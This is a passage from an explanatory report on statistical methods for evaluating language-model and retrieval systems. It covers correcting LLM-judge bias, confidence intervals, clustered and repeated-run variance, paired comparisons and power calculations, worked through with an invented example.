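[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)².

The three terms in the brackets come from the limited number of further answers, the estimate of specificity from 10 answers, and the estimate of sensitivity from 40. In the example, they are 0.00034, 0.00084 and 0.00144. Their sum divided by 0.36 is 0.0073, which gives a 95% margin of 1.96 × √0.0073, or about 17 percentage points. For small samples, Lee and colleagues recommend adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts used to estimate each error rate, which gives a margin of about 18 points.

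The 50 expert labels alone have a margin of about 11 points, so the team would have had a more precise estimate without the judge. Marking more answers with the judge hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would leave a margin of 16 points. The correction is this imprecise because it uses the expert labels only to measure the judge's errors and leaves out the direct evidence that the experts accepted 40 of 50 randomly chosen answers.

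The estimate also depends heavily on single answers. If the judge had rejected 6 or 8 of the 10 incorrect answers, with the other figures unchanged, the corrected score would be 76% or 83%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to reduce this instability. It estimates the system's score and the judge's error rates together, and uses the expert labels to keep the error rates within a plausible range. The method reduced the average squared error of the estimate by up to 9%, or by up to 30% when it also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence, but it introduces some bias.

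Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge beats the experts' labels alone, assuming an unlimited supply of judge-marked answers. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the expert sample is large, no system benefits unless both are above 85%. For a system that is right 80% of the time, both must be about 89%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier test.

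Needing to estimate the judge's error rates can also change a decision. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system's error rate is below a limit. Suppose a firm will buy system A only if fewer than 30% of its answers are wrong. For a system exactly at that limit, the invented judge would reject 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 28% of the answers. It rejected 22% of A's. The firm accepts a 5% risk of passing a system that is at the limit. If it knew the judge's error rates exactly, it could pass any system with a rejection rate below about 25%, so A would pass. If it estimated those error rates from 50 answers, the threshold would drop to about 18%, and A would fail.

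### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a method published in 2023, combines the two kinds of label differently. It starts from the judge's score on the further answers and adds the average difference between the experts' and the judge's marks on the answers that both have marked:

estimate = judge's score on the further answers + (experts' score − judge's score on the shared answers).

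On the 50 shared answers, the experts accepted 40 and the judge accepted 39, so the estimate is 0.78 + (0.80 − 0.78) = 0.80. The method doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

The estimate's variance is the variance of the judge's marks divided by 500, plus the variance of the differences divided by 50. The judge's marks have a variance of 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.172. The difference is 1 for the four correct answers that the judge rejected, −1 for the three incorrect ones it accepted, and 0 for the other 43, so its variance is 0.140. The total is 0.172/500 + 0.140/50 = 0.0031, for a margin of about 11 points, which is practically the same as with the experts alone.

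The basic method relies too much on a judge that is often wrong. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a version that mixes the prediction-powered estimate with the experts' own score. The prediction-powered estimate gets the weight

*λ* = covariance of the experts' and the judge's marks / [(1 + *n*/*N*) × variance of the judge's marks],

where *n* is now the number of answers with expert marks and *N* the number of further answers. The covariance measures how far the two sets of marks move together. Both accepted 36 of the 50 answers, so it is 0.72 − 0.80 × 0.78 = 0.096. The weight is then 0.096 / (1.1 × 0.172) = 0.51, and the margin falls to about 9 points. In practice it is slightly wider, because the team has to estimate the weight from the same 50 answers.

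| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 expert labels alone | 80% | 11 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 80% | 17 points |
| Prediction-powered | 80% | 11 points |
| Prediction-powered, tuned weight | 80% | 9 points |

The tuned version is the best choice if the further questions come from the same population as the first 50. If they don't, prediction-powered inference can be biased even when Rogan–Gladen isn't. Suppose the further questions are harder and A answers only 60% of them correctly, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge then accepts 66%. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 60%, which is right, while basic prediction-powered inference gives 0.66 + 0.02 = 68%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. But their argument requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets, and judges probably make more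 mistakes on harder questions. Drawing the expert-marked answers at random from the set that the judge will mark is safer.

### How many expert labels a judge can save

With the tuned weight, the 50 expert labels are worth about as much as 72 would be alone. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can do better with the same random samples, unless it also uses information about the individual questions. The limit depends on the correlation *ρ* between the judge's marks and the experts'. Even with an unlimited number of judge-marked answers, the expert labels can't count for more than

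1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

times their number. In the example *ρ* is 0.58, so the factor is 1.5 and the 50 labels can never be worth more than 75.

Their main result is that *ρ*² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the tested model is right. The factor is then at most 2, so the judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. This is because a good model makes few mistakes for the judge to find. If a model is right 90% of the time and the judge errs on at least 10% of the answers, the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, so its rejections are weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

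High agreement with experts therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge is useful. If a system answers 95% of questions correctly, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with the experts 95% of the time but doesn't reduce the number of expert labels needed. A weak judge can also rank a better model below a worse one. Suppose the judge marks multiple-choice answers by comparing them with its own. A model then loses a point whenever it correctly answers a question that the judge gets wrong, so the models that improve on the judge most can score lowest.

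In experiments on general-knowledge questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found that using a model as judge could cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when leading models of the time judged much weaker ones. The reduction was somewhat larger when the judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, but it was still less than half for the strongest models. The models in these experiments are from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on the models used.

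A judge helps more when it is much more accurate than the system. The judge in the invented example agrees with the experts on 86% of the answers, only slightly more often than A is right. If it had made two errors on the 50 answers, one of each kind, instead of seven, the margin of error with 500 further answers would be about 6 points, and the 50 expert labels could be as informative as up to 200 labels without a judge.

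One way to get such a judge is to give it reference answers, because comparing an answer with a reference is usually easier than answering the question. Dorner and colleagues assume that judging is about as hard as answering, so their limit of 2 need not apply to judges with reference answers. But experts have to write the references, and at the pace of Asai and colleagues' annotators, writing 500 more questions with answers would take about 467 hours. Writing 22 more questions and having an expert mark A's answers to them would take about 26 hours and narrow the margin as much as the invented judge does.

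A judge is therefore useful mainly to teams that already have hundreds of questions with reference answers and find the marking too expensive. Experts then need to mark only a sample of the answers from each new version of the system. Teams can also add questions from user logs and run the judge without reference answers, but it will probably make more errors, which would make the expert labels less useful.

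### A bias that more questions cannot remove

Many published scores come from a judge without correction. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) used about 350,000 judgments by nine judges to examine how much adding questions improves such scores. Most of the systems were 14 models, each run with three prompts, and the judges scored their answers from 0 to 5.

In Anand's model, a score is the sum of several effects. Some systems are better than others, some questions are harder, and some judges are more generous. None of this distorts a comparison if every system faces the same questions and judges. The problems come from interactions, such as a system that does unusually well on certain questions, or a judge that particularly likes one system's style. With *n*ᵢ questions, *n*ⱼ judges and *n*ᵣ repeated runs, the error variance of a system's average score is

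σ²(system × question)/*n*ᵢ + σ²(system × judge)/*n*ⱼ + σ²(system × question × judge)/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ) + σ²(repeated runs)/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ*n*ᵣ).

The number of questions doesn't appear in the system-by-judge term. If a judge gives system A an extra 0.3 points because it likes A's layout, it will do so on 5,000 questions as well as on 50. Reliability is the variance between systems divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. With one judge and ever more questions, it approaches a ceiling:

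reliability → σ²(system) / [σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge)].

The height of the ceiling depends on which judges count. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an older one and a second copy of another judge that ran through a different provider. Leaving these three out raised every ceiling:

| Question set | All nine judges | Six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
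| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |
| Anand's own selection | 0.746 | 0.929 |

Researchers often ask for a reliability of 0.8. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions for chatbots, reaching 0.8 with 30 questions takes 25 judges if all nine judges are treated as typical, but only five if just the six current judges are. Anand concludes that a single current judge can't reach 0.8 on MT-Bench with any number of questions, but this is less certain than it sounds because the interval around the estimate of 0.798 runs from 0.68 to 0.87, which includes 0.8. The safer conclusion is that a reliability figure means little unless the researchers say which judges they considered.

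The instructions matter about as much as the choice of judges. Anand also ran MT-Bench with the benchmark's own instructions, which use a scale from 1 to 10 and supply reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the same systems and questions, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3.

Asking judges which of two answers is better, instead of for a score, nearly removed the ceiling. Four judges compared each system's answers with those of GPT-4o mini on 24 questions. The ceiling was 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1, though the calculation included only 11 systems. Without the oldest models it was still at least 0.95. But the judges favoured whichever answer they saw first. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second, and for one system the gap was 25 points. Developers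 should run every comparison in both orders.

Pairwise comparison suits a team that wants to rank systems, but it can't replace a score like 40 out of 50, because a judge can prefer one of two wrong answers. Reliable judgments aren't necessarily correct. On a set of summaries that experts had rated, going from one judge and 10 texts to nine judges and 50 texts raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but agreement with the experts' ranking (Kendall's τ) rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

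The ceiling applies to people too. On the same summaries, experts differed more than the LLM judges in which systems they favoured, relative to the real differences between systems. Anand thinks this old dataset probably makes the LLM judges look better than they are, though.

Expert labels can correct for a judge's bias towards a system if the experts mark that system's own answers. In the invented example, the correction for A came from 50 of A's answers, so it includes any bias the judge has towards A's style. The judge's bias may be different for B, so the team would need expert marks on B's answers to correct B's score.

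### The choice of judge and the wording of its prompt

A team that uses one judge with one prompt can't see how much its score depends on those choices. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured this on 141 answers from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety test. Three judges marked the answers with several versions of the prompt. The analysis divided the uncertainty of the average score among its sources:

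| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between answers within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular answers | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the prompt's wording | 12.4% |
| Wording of the prompt, averaged over judges | under 0.5% |

Wording had little effect on average, but its effect varied by judge. A team that tried several wordings with a single judge could therefore get noticeably different scores.

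The usual standard error counts only the variation between answers. In Messing's analyses of safety and of political ideology, it was 53% to 70% smaller than a standard error that included the other sources of error, such as the choice of judge, so the margins of error should have been two to three times as wide. Adding more answers makes the usual interval miss the true value more often, because the interval gets narrower while the error from the choice of judge stays the same.

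Averaging over three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design with five wordings and eight repetitions cost 120 times as much and reduced it by only another 5%. Messing recommends a small pilot with several judges and prompts to find the largest source of error before spending more. In most of the applications, the largest source was the choice of judge. The safety figures rest on only three judges, and 94% of the answers were clearly safe, so the shares could be quite different for legal or medical answers.

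Such a pilot shows how much judges differ, but not which of them is right. The hypothetical team should choose the judge and prompt that best match the experts on a separate set of answers, such as those from the pilot round. If it chose them using its 50 expert-marked answers, the judge would look better on those answers than it really is, and a correction based on them would have the same error. The team should then mark the 50 shared answers and the 500 further ones with exactly the same model version and prompt.

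## The uncertainty of one system's score

System A answered 40 of the 50 invented questions correctly. If the marks are right, that count is exact, so an interval around the 80% must be for some other number. It could be for A's average score over many runs on the same 50 questions, which may differ from 80% because a language model can answer a question differently each time. Or it could be for A's score on the larger group of questions that the 50 stand for. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

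Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have very different uncertainty. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) describes the extreme case of a system that always solves half the problems in a set and never solves the other half. Its score on that set is 50% in every run, but another 50 problems from the same source could easily give 44% or 56%. A developer checking whether an update changed the answers to a fixed set needs benchmark accuracy, while a firm deciding whether to buy system A needs generalized accuracy, because its staff will ask other questions.

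If experts wrote many sets of 50 questions from the same population and computed a 95% confidence interval for A's generalized accuracy from each set, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval doesn't account for marking errors by experts or an LLM judge.

### Hand-picked questions

This definition assumes that the questions were drawn at random, which they almost never are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives standard errors by assuming that the questions come from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. A critic can object that the experts on the invented archive just wrote down questions they thought of. Without a random draw, the 95% would not refer to any repeated samples, so the interval would be meaningless.

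*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) makes a related argument about models that select studies for systematic reviews. If researchers know the right decision for every abstract in a review, they have the whole population, so there is no sampling error. The paper accepts intervals when researchers check a random subset of the abstracts to decide whether a model can handle the rest. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested models on the most recent problems from the coding site LeetCode. They concede that treating these problems as a random sample is an idealisation.

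The usual reply is that the experts could have written 50 other questions, and that the interval measures how much A's score depends on which similar questions they chose. This is convincing if the experts had no idea which questions A would get right, though the formula may still need small corrections. For example, if they had decided in advance to write 30 questions that need one provision and 20 that need two, that mix would not vary by chance, and A's margin of error would fall from 11.1 to 10.6 percentage points.

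But the reply applies only to questions that the same people would write under the same instructions. In the Warsaw study, one search program scored 84.9% on the generated questions, with a margin of only 1.6 points, but 54.5% on the students' questions. The interval was probably about right for further generated questions but useless for predicting what students would experience.

Intervals for hand-picked questions are informative, but they usually understate the uncertainty about how a system would score on users' questions. They are most useful as a warning against relying on small differences. If choosing other, similar questions could move a score by ten points, nobody should rely on a difference of three points, however well the experts chose.

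### Four intervals for 40 out of 50

The textbook interval for a share *p* of *n* questions is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The square root is the standard error, which is 5.7 points for A, so the interval runs from 69% to 91%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. It also uses the observed score in place of the unknown true score to compute the standard error.

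Wilson's interval, from 1927, avoids that substitution. It contains every true score *θ* for which the observed 80% would be within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from *θ* itself. Solving for *θ* gives

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For A, this interval is 67% to 89%. It extends further below 80% than above it because scores vary more when the true score is closer to 50%.

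The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact probabilities. Its lower end is the true score at which A would have a 2.5% chance of answering 40 or more questions correctly, and its upper end is the true score at which A would have a 2.5% chance of answering 40 or fewer correctly. The interval contains the true score at least 95% of the time, but it is often wider than necessary.

The Beta posterior is a Bayesian method that starts by treating every true score from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. After *k* correct answers in *n*, the updated probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *k* and 1 + *n* − *k*, here 41 and 11. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Given the starting assumption, the true score has a 95% probability of being in the interval. People often mistakenly read ordinary confidence intervals this way.

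The choice matters more when a system makes no errors. None of A's 50 answers cited an invented section of a law, so its observed rate of this error is 0.

| Interval | Share correct, 40 of 50 | Failure rate, 0 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 69% to 91% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 67% to 89% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 66% to 90% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Beta posterior | 67% to 89% | 0.05% to 7.0% |

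The textbook interval has no width, as if 50 questions had proved that A never invents a source. Since a failure rate can't be below 0, a one-sided bound is a better summary here. The 95% upper bound *f* is the failure rate at which A would have a 5% chance of getting through all 50 questions without a failure:

(1 − *f*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%.

The textbook interval can also go past 100%. For 47 correct answers out of 50, it ends at 100.6%.

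### How often the intervals contain the true score

Bowyer and colleagues tested these intervals on simulated results, where they knew the true scores. They drew 100 true scores evenly between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They repeated this five times. Textbook intervals contained the true score too rarely, especially in the smallest sets. Even with 100 questions, their 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also did poorly. Wilson's interval and the Beta posterior contained the true score close to 95% of the time at every size.

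An average over all true scores hides where the textbook interval fails. For 50 questions, the exact probabilities are easy to compute:

| True score | Textbook interval contains it | Wilson's interval contains it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93.8% | 95.1% |
| 95% | 92.0% | 96.2% |
| 98% | 63.5% | 92.2% |

A system that is right 98% of the time will answer every question correctly in 36% of 50-question sets, and each time the textbook interval shrinks to a single point. For a system like A, the textbook interval is only slightly too optimistic.

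The simulation favours the Beta posterior because it drew the true scores from the distribution that the posterior assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated mostly good or mostly bad models instead, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the textbook ones. Wilson's interval assumes nothing about how the true scores are distributed, so its good results are more convincing. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends it for right-or-wrong scores on 15 to 100 items, after simulations that included subsets of real benchmark results. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

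Miller recommends the standard error from the central limit theorem, and suggests printing it in parentheses beside every score, along with the number of questions. For A that would be 80% (5.7%) on 50 questions. Bowyer and colleagues, who warn against the theorem in their paper's title, disagree with Miller mostly about sample size. Miller's argument assumes a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the theorem for sets with thousands. Both want every score reported with a measure of uncertainty, and both treat the questions as a sample from a larger population. For a few dozen questions, Bowyer and colleagues are right, and since Wilson's interval is just as easy to compute, there is little reason to use the interval based on the theorem at any size.

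Miller's general formula has one advantage, which is that it works for fractional scores such as strict vital recall or points from a rubric:

standard error = √(sum of (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1))),

where *s*ᵢ is the score on question *i* and *s̄* the average. Wilson's interval is only for right-or-wrong marks. Putting an average rubric score into *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* makes the interval too wide, because rubric scores vary less than zeros and ones with the same average.

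The score for each type of question is much less certain than the total. A scored 27 of 30 on one-provision questions (Wilson interval 74% to 97%) and 13 of 20 on two-provision questions (43% to 82%).

### Several questions about one document

All these intervals assume that each question is a separate piece of evidence. Experts often write several questions about one document because reading it takes time. If the search program handles that document badly, A may fail all those questions for the same reason.

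Miller's clustered standard error allows for this. It adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

√(*SE*² + (1/*n*²) × sum of (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)).

Here *SE* is the ordinary standard error, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different questions *i* and *j* about the same document. A pair increases the sum if A got both questions right or both wrong, and decreases it if A got only one right.

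Suppose the 50 invented questions cover ten statutes, with five questions on each. System A answers all five questions correctly on six statutes, four on each of two others, two on another, and none on the last, for a total of 40 correct answers. The sum over pairs is 18, so the clustered standard error is √(0.0032 + 18/2500) = 0.102. This is 1.8 times the ordinary standard error of 0.057, and the margin grows from 11 to 20 points. The 50 questions then give about as much precision as 15 independent ones.

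Real test sets show similar effects. Miller found that, for Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks each mathematics question in several languages, and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.

The correction is needed if the ten statutes represent hundreds of others, and the margin is then 20 points. If the archive held only these ten, the only uncertainty would come from the choice of questions within each statute, and the margin would be about 7 points.

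The clustered formula is unreliable with few groups. If A had answered exactly four of five questions correctly for every statute, the formula would give a standard error of 0. The program in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) resamples whole groups instead, but its interval would also have zero width in this case. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered textbook intervals missed the true score too often on small sets. The only method that worked at all sizes was a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate, scattered around an overall rate. The simulated data came from that same model, so it had an advantage here too. Writing one question per document is safer where possible. If that takes too long, the report on the test should give the number of documents beside the number of questions.

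### Variation between questions and between runs

Running A again on the same 50 questions would probably not give exactly 40 correct answers. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that A answers question *i* correctly in any one run. With *n* questions and *R* runs of each, the variance of the average score is

(*B* + *W*/*R*) / *n*.

*B* is the variance of *p*ᵢ between questions, and *W* is the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), the variance between runs. More runs per question reduce only the part due to *W*, while more questions reduce both parts.

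Suppose A always answers 35 of the 50 questions correctly, never answers 5 correctly, and is right half the time on the other 10. Its average is still 80%, *W* is 10 × 0.25/50 = 0.05, and *B* is 0.11. The margins below use the textbook formula because it is simplest.

| Runs per question | Margin for similar questions | Margin for these 50 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1 points | 6.2 points |
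| 2 | 10.2 points | 4.4 points |
| 5 | 9.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Unlimited | 9.2 points | 0 |

For five runs of 50 questions, the correct margin is 9.6 points for similar questions and 2.8 points for these 50 alone. Treating the runs as 250 separate answers gives a margin of 5.0 points, which is too small for the first purpose and too large for the second.

Zhou and colleagues found errors of the same size in real data. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 coding problems, with two prompts. Pooling the runs made the typical interval 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. Unlimited runs could narrow the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% at best. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five, so repetition had little variation to average out.

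Repeated runs help more in Miller's worked example, which assumes that the probabilities *p*ᵢ are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A second run then cuts the variance by a third, and unlimited runs cut it by two-thirds. In Zhou and colleagues' data, unlimited runs would typically cut it by only about a quarter. Their problems were mostly either easy or impossible for a given model, and they used a low temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers less random. Repetition would probably help more at a higher temperature.

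Lowering the temperature to get steadier scores doesn't solve the problem. In another of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, again with *p*ᵢ spread evenly. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, so *W* falls from 1/6 to 0. But every *p*ᵢ becomes 0 or 1, so *B* rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total for a single run is still 1/4, and at temperature 0 more runs can't reduce it. Miller advises against changing the temperature unless the system will be used at that setting.

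### Dividing a testing budget

In an agentic system, which plans its own searches, both the searches and the answers vary between runs. Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, compared three ways of spending about 34 million tokens on tests of such systems. They used existing questions that require facts from several documents. The standard errors are in points of the word-overlap score F1:

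| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

The design with the most questions had a standard error 33% lower than the one with five answers per search, and 12.6% lower than the one with three searches. If the extra answers and searches had added no information, the reductions would have been about 38% and 18%, so repetition made up for only part of the precision lost by asking fewer questions. Setting the temperature to 0 cut disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4% but left the standard error almost the same, much as in Miller's example.

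These standard errors are for the difference between two ways of searching, one of which used earlier results to plan the next query, and not for one system's score. Repeating each question may matter more when measuring a difference than when measuring a single score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that variation between answers to the same question usually exceeded variation between questions, because the same questions are hard for similar models and that shared difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Ning and colleagues found that two searches per question were too few to separate the sources of variation. On 48 questions, the share of variation they attributed to questions fell from 70% to 32% when they ran five searches instead of two.

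Neither result means that repeating a question is better than adding a new one at the same price, since a new question reduces both kinds of variation. But the two rarely cost the same. Ning and colleagues could not say whether more questions or more answers were the better use of money, as opposed to tokens. Their questions also came from public test sets with reference answers, so adding one required only more computing, whereas an expert has to write each new question for the invented archive.

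Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of runs when a question costs *c*₁ and a run costs *c*₂:

*R* = √((*W*/*B*) × (*c*₁/*c*₂)).

Asai and colleagues' annotators took 56 minutes to write a question and its reference answer, and marking an answer took about 14 minutes in *ExpertQA*. With these times, *W* = 0.05 and *B* = 0.11, the best number of runs per question is about 1.35, so one run and two runs are about equally good if an expert marks every answer. If an LLM judge marked the answers instead, and each run and its marking cost a hundredth as much as writing a question and its reference answer, the best number would be about seven. Even then, running the same 50 questions seven times instead of once would narrow the margin only from 11.1 to 9.5 points.

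### What repeated runs offer when the questions have run out

Often the experts have no time to write more questions, so the number is fixed. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) studies the benefit of collecting more answers to each question in this case. Repeated runs narrow the interval slightly and also show how dependable a system is. In the example above, A's average is 80%, but over five runs it would answer about 71% of the questions correctly every time and 89% at least once. Another system with the same average could answer the same 40 questions correctly in every run. Users who need consistent advice would prefer that system, but a single run wouldn't show the difference.

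In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) measured this on an agentic assistant for product documentation, running each of 739 questions ten times. The assistant retrieved the right page in 61.5% of all runs. It found the page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. More runs would raise the 69.4% and lower the 50.9%. These figures measure the reliability of retrieval, not of the answers, because an answer can be correct without the right page or wrong with it.

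Gupta and colleagues also traced where two runs with different answers first diverged. In 43.9% of such pairs, the runs first diverged in their searches, most often because the model had issued a different number of searches at the first step. A developer might be able to hold that number constant. In 185 pairs, the assistant followed the same steps and still made directly contradictory factual claims, which no change to the search program would prevent.

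According to Zhou and colleagues, two or three runs are enough to get a rough estimate of *B* and *W*, and so to decide whether more runs are worthwhile. If the score is based only on the conclusion, the expert can give the same mark to all answers to a question that reach the same conclusion. Gupta and colleagues found that the wording often changed between runs even when the meaning didn't, so a person or a model has to compare meanings to find these answers.

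## Comparing two systems on the same questions

Systems A and B answered the same 50 invented questions, 40 and 35 of them correctly. Wilson's interval is 67% to 89% for A alone and 56% to 81% for B alone. These intervals overlap, but that doesn't show that the systems are equally good. Each interval allows for the luck of getting easy or hard questions, and A and B shared that luck. A better comparison looks at how the systems did on each question:

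| | B correct | B incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct | 31 | 9 | 40 |
| A incorrect | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

The systems were both right or both wrong on 37 questions, which favours neither. On each of the other 13, called discordant questions, only one system was right.

### What 13 discordant questions can show

McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 9–4 if the systems were equally good. Each discordant question would then be equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. The probability of 9 or more heads in 13 tosses is 1,093/8,192 = 0.133. A split this uneven in B's favour would be equally likely, so the two-sided *p*-value is twice that, or 0.27. Researchers usually call a difference significant if *p* is below 0.05. Chandrahas uses this exact version of the test for fewer than 25 discordant questions and an approximation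 for more.

The totals alone don't determine the result. If A had correctly answered the same 35 questions as B and five others, the split would be 5–0 and *p* would be 0.06. If the systems had never failed the same question, the split would be 15–10 and *p* would be 0.42. Readers can't tell these cases apart from a report that gives only 80% and 70%.

Pairing also narrows the confidence interval for the gap. Each question gets a score of 1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was right, and 0 otherwise. These scores have a variance of 13/50 − 0.10² = 0.25, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.25/50) = 7.1 points and the 95% interval runs from −4 to 24 points. If A and B had answered two separate sets of 50 questions, the interval would run from −7 to 27 points, and each set would need about 74 questions to match the paired precision. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance because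 it requires no extra questions, though it does require that the systems tend to get the same questions wrong.

The same approach works for fractional scores such as strict vital recall. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a randomisation test. The test repeatedly swaps the two systems' scores at random within each question and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. When several questions concern the same research paper, the test swaps their scores together.

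The program that calculates the interval must receive a separate difference for each question. *RAGWarrant* (2026) describes an early comparison in which one system led by 0.0488 and the interval had zero width. The data had 49,850 rows, from 4,985 examples and ten random seeds, but every row contained the same overall difference between the systems. The developers kept the result on record and marked it inconclusive.

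Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that the usual paired intervals contain the true difference too rarely when there are few questions. In the 5–0 case above, for example, the textbook interval runs from 2 to 18 points and excludes zero, although the exact test isn't significant. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method instead. A simple one starts by treating all combinations of rates for the four cells of the table as equally likely, then updates on the counts. It gives a 91% probability that A is better, a 73% probability that A is better by at least 5 points, and a 95% interval for the difference from −4 to 23 points. Their own paired method is more elaborate, but they also accept the shortcut of updating each system's score separately, which here gives an 87% probability that A is better.

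A firm choosing between the systems can use all three results, but each measures something different. The *p*-value of 0.27 means only that equally good systems would often produce a split like this, not that there is a 27% chance they are equal. The interval shows which gaps are compatible with the data, from a small advantage for B to a very large one for A. The 91% is closest to what the firm wants to know. If A and B cost the same, the firm should choose A, since the evidence favours A and waiting for significance would gain nothing. If A costs much more, a 73% chance of a 5-point improvement may not be enough.

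The 91% probability depends on the starting assumption, which allows for very large differences between the systems. If A is just B with a reworded prompt, a large difference was unlikely from the outset, and the probability should be closer to 50%.

### How many questions a comparison needs

The statistical power of a test is the probability that it finds a significant difference when there really is one. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Let *d* be the share of discordant questions, *δ* the true gap and *n* the number of questions. The standard error of the observed gap is √((*d* − *δ*²)/*n*). The result is significant if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. One time in five, chance puts the observed gap more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one, so for 80% power the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

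*δ* = 2.80 × √((*d* − *δ*²)/*n*), which gives *n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *δ*²)/*δ*².

If 26% of the questions are discordant and the gap is 10 points, *n* is 7.85 × 0.25/0.01 = 196, or about 200 questions. The exact test needs slightly more questions. The last column assumes, as before, that writing a question and its reference answer takes 56 minutes and marking each of the two answers takes about 14 minutes.

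| True gap | Questions if 26% are discordant | Questions if 13% are discordant | Expert time at 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 43 | – | 60 hours |
| 15 points | 83 | – | 115 hours |
| 10 points | 196 | 94 | 270 hours |
| 5 points | 808 | 400 | 1,130 hours |
| 3 points | 2,260 | 1,126 | 3,150 hours |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. A gap of a given size takes fewer questions to detect when the two systems rarely disagree, but it can't exceed the share of questions on which they disagree. The dashes mark combinations that this limit rules out.

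The power calculation should use the smallest gap that would matter to the user, not the observed gap. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) advises against computing power from the result of the same experiment. The share of discordant questions can come from a pilot or from earlier versions of the systems.

If A's true lead is 10 points, the exact test on 50 questions detects it only about one time in five. The result can't be significant unless the observed gap is at least 12 points, so every significant result would overstate the true lead. Card and colleagues warn that underpowered experiments exaggerate real differences in this way and occasionally reverse them.

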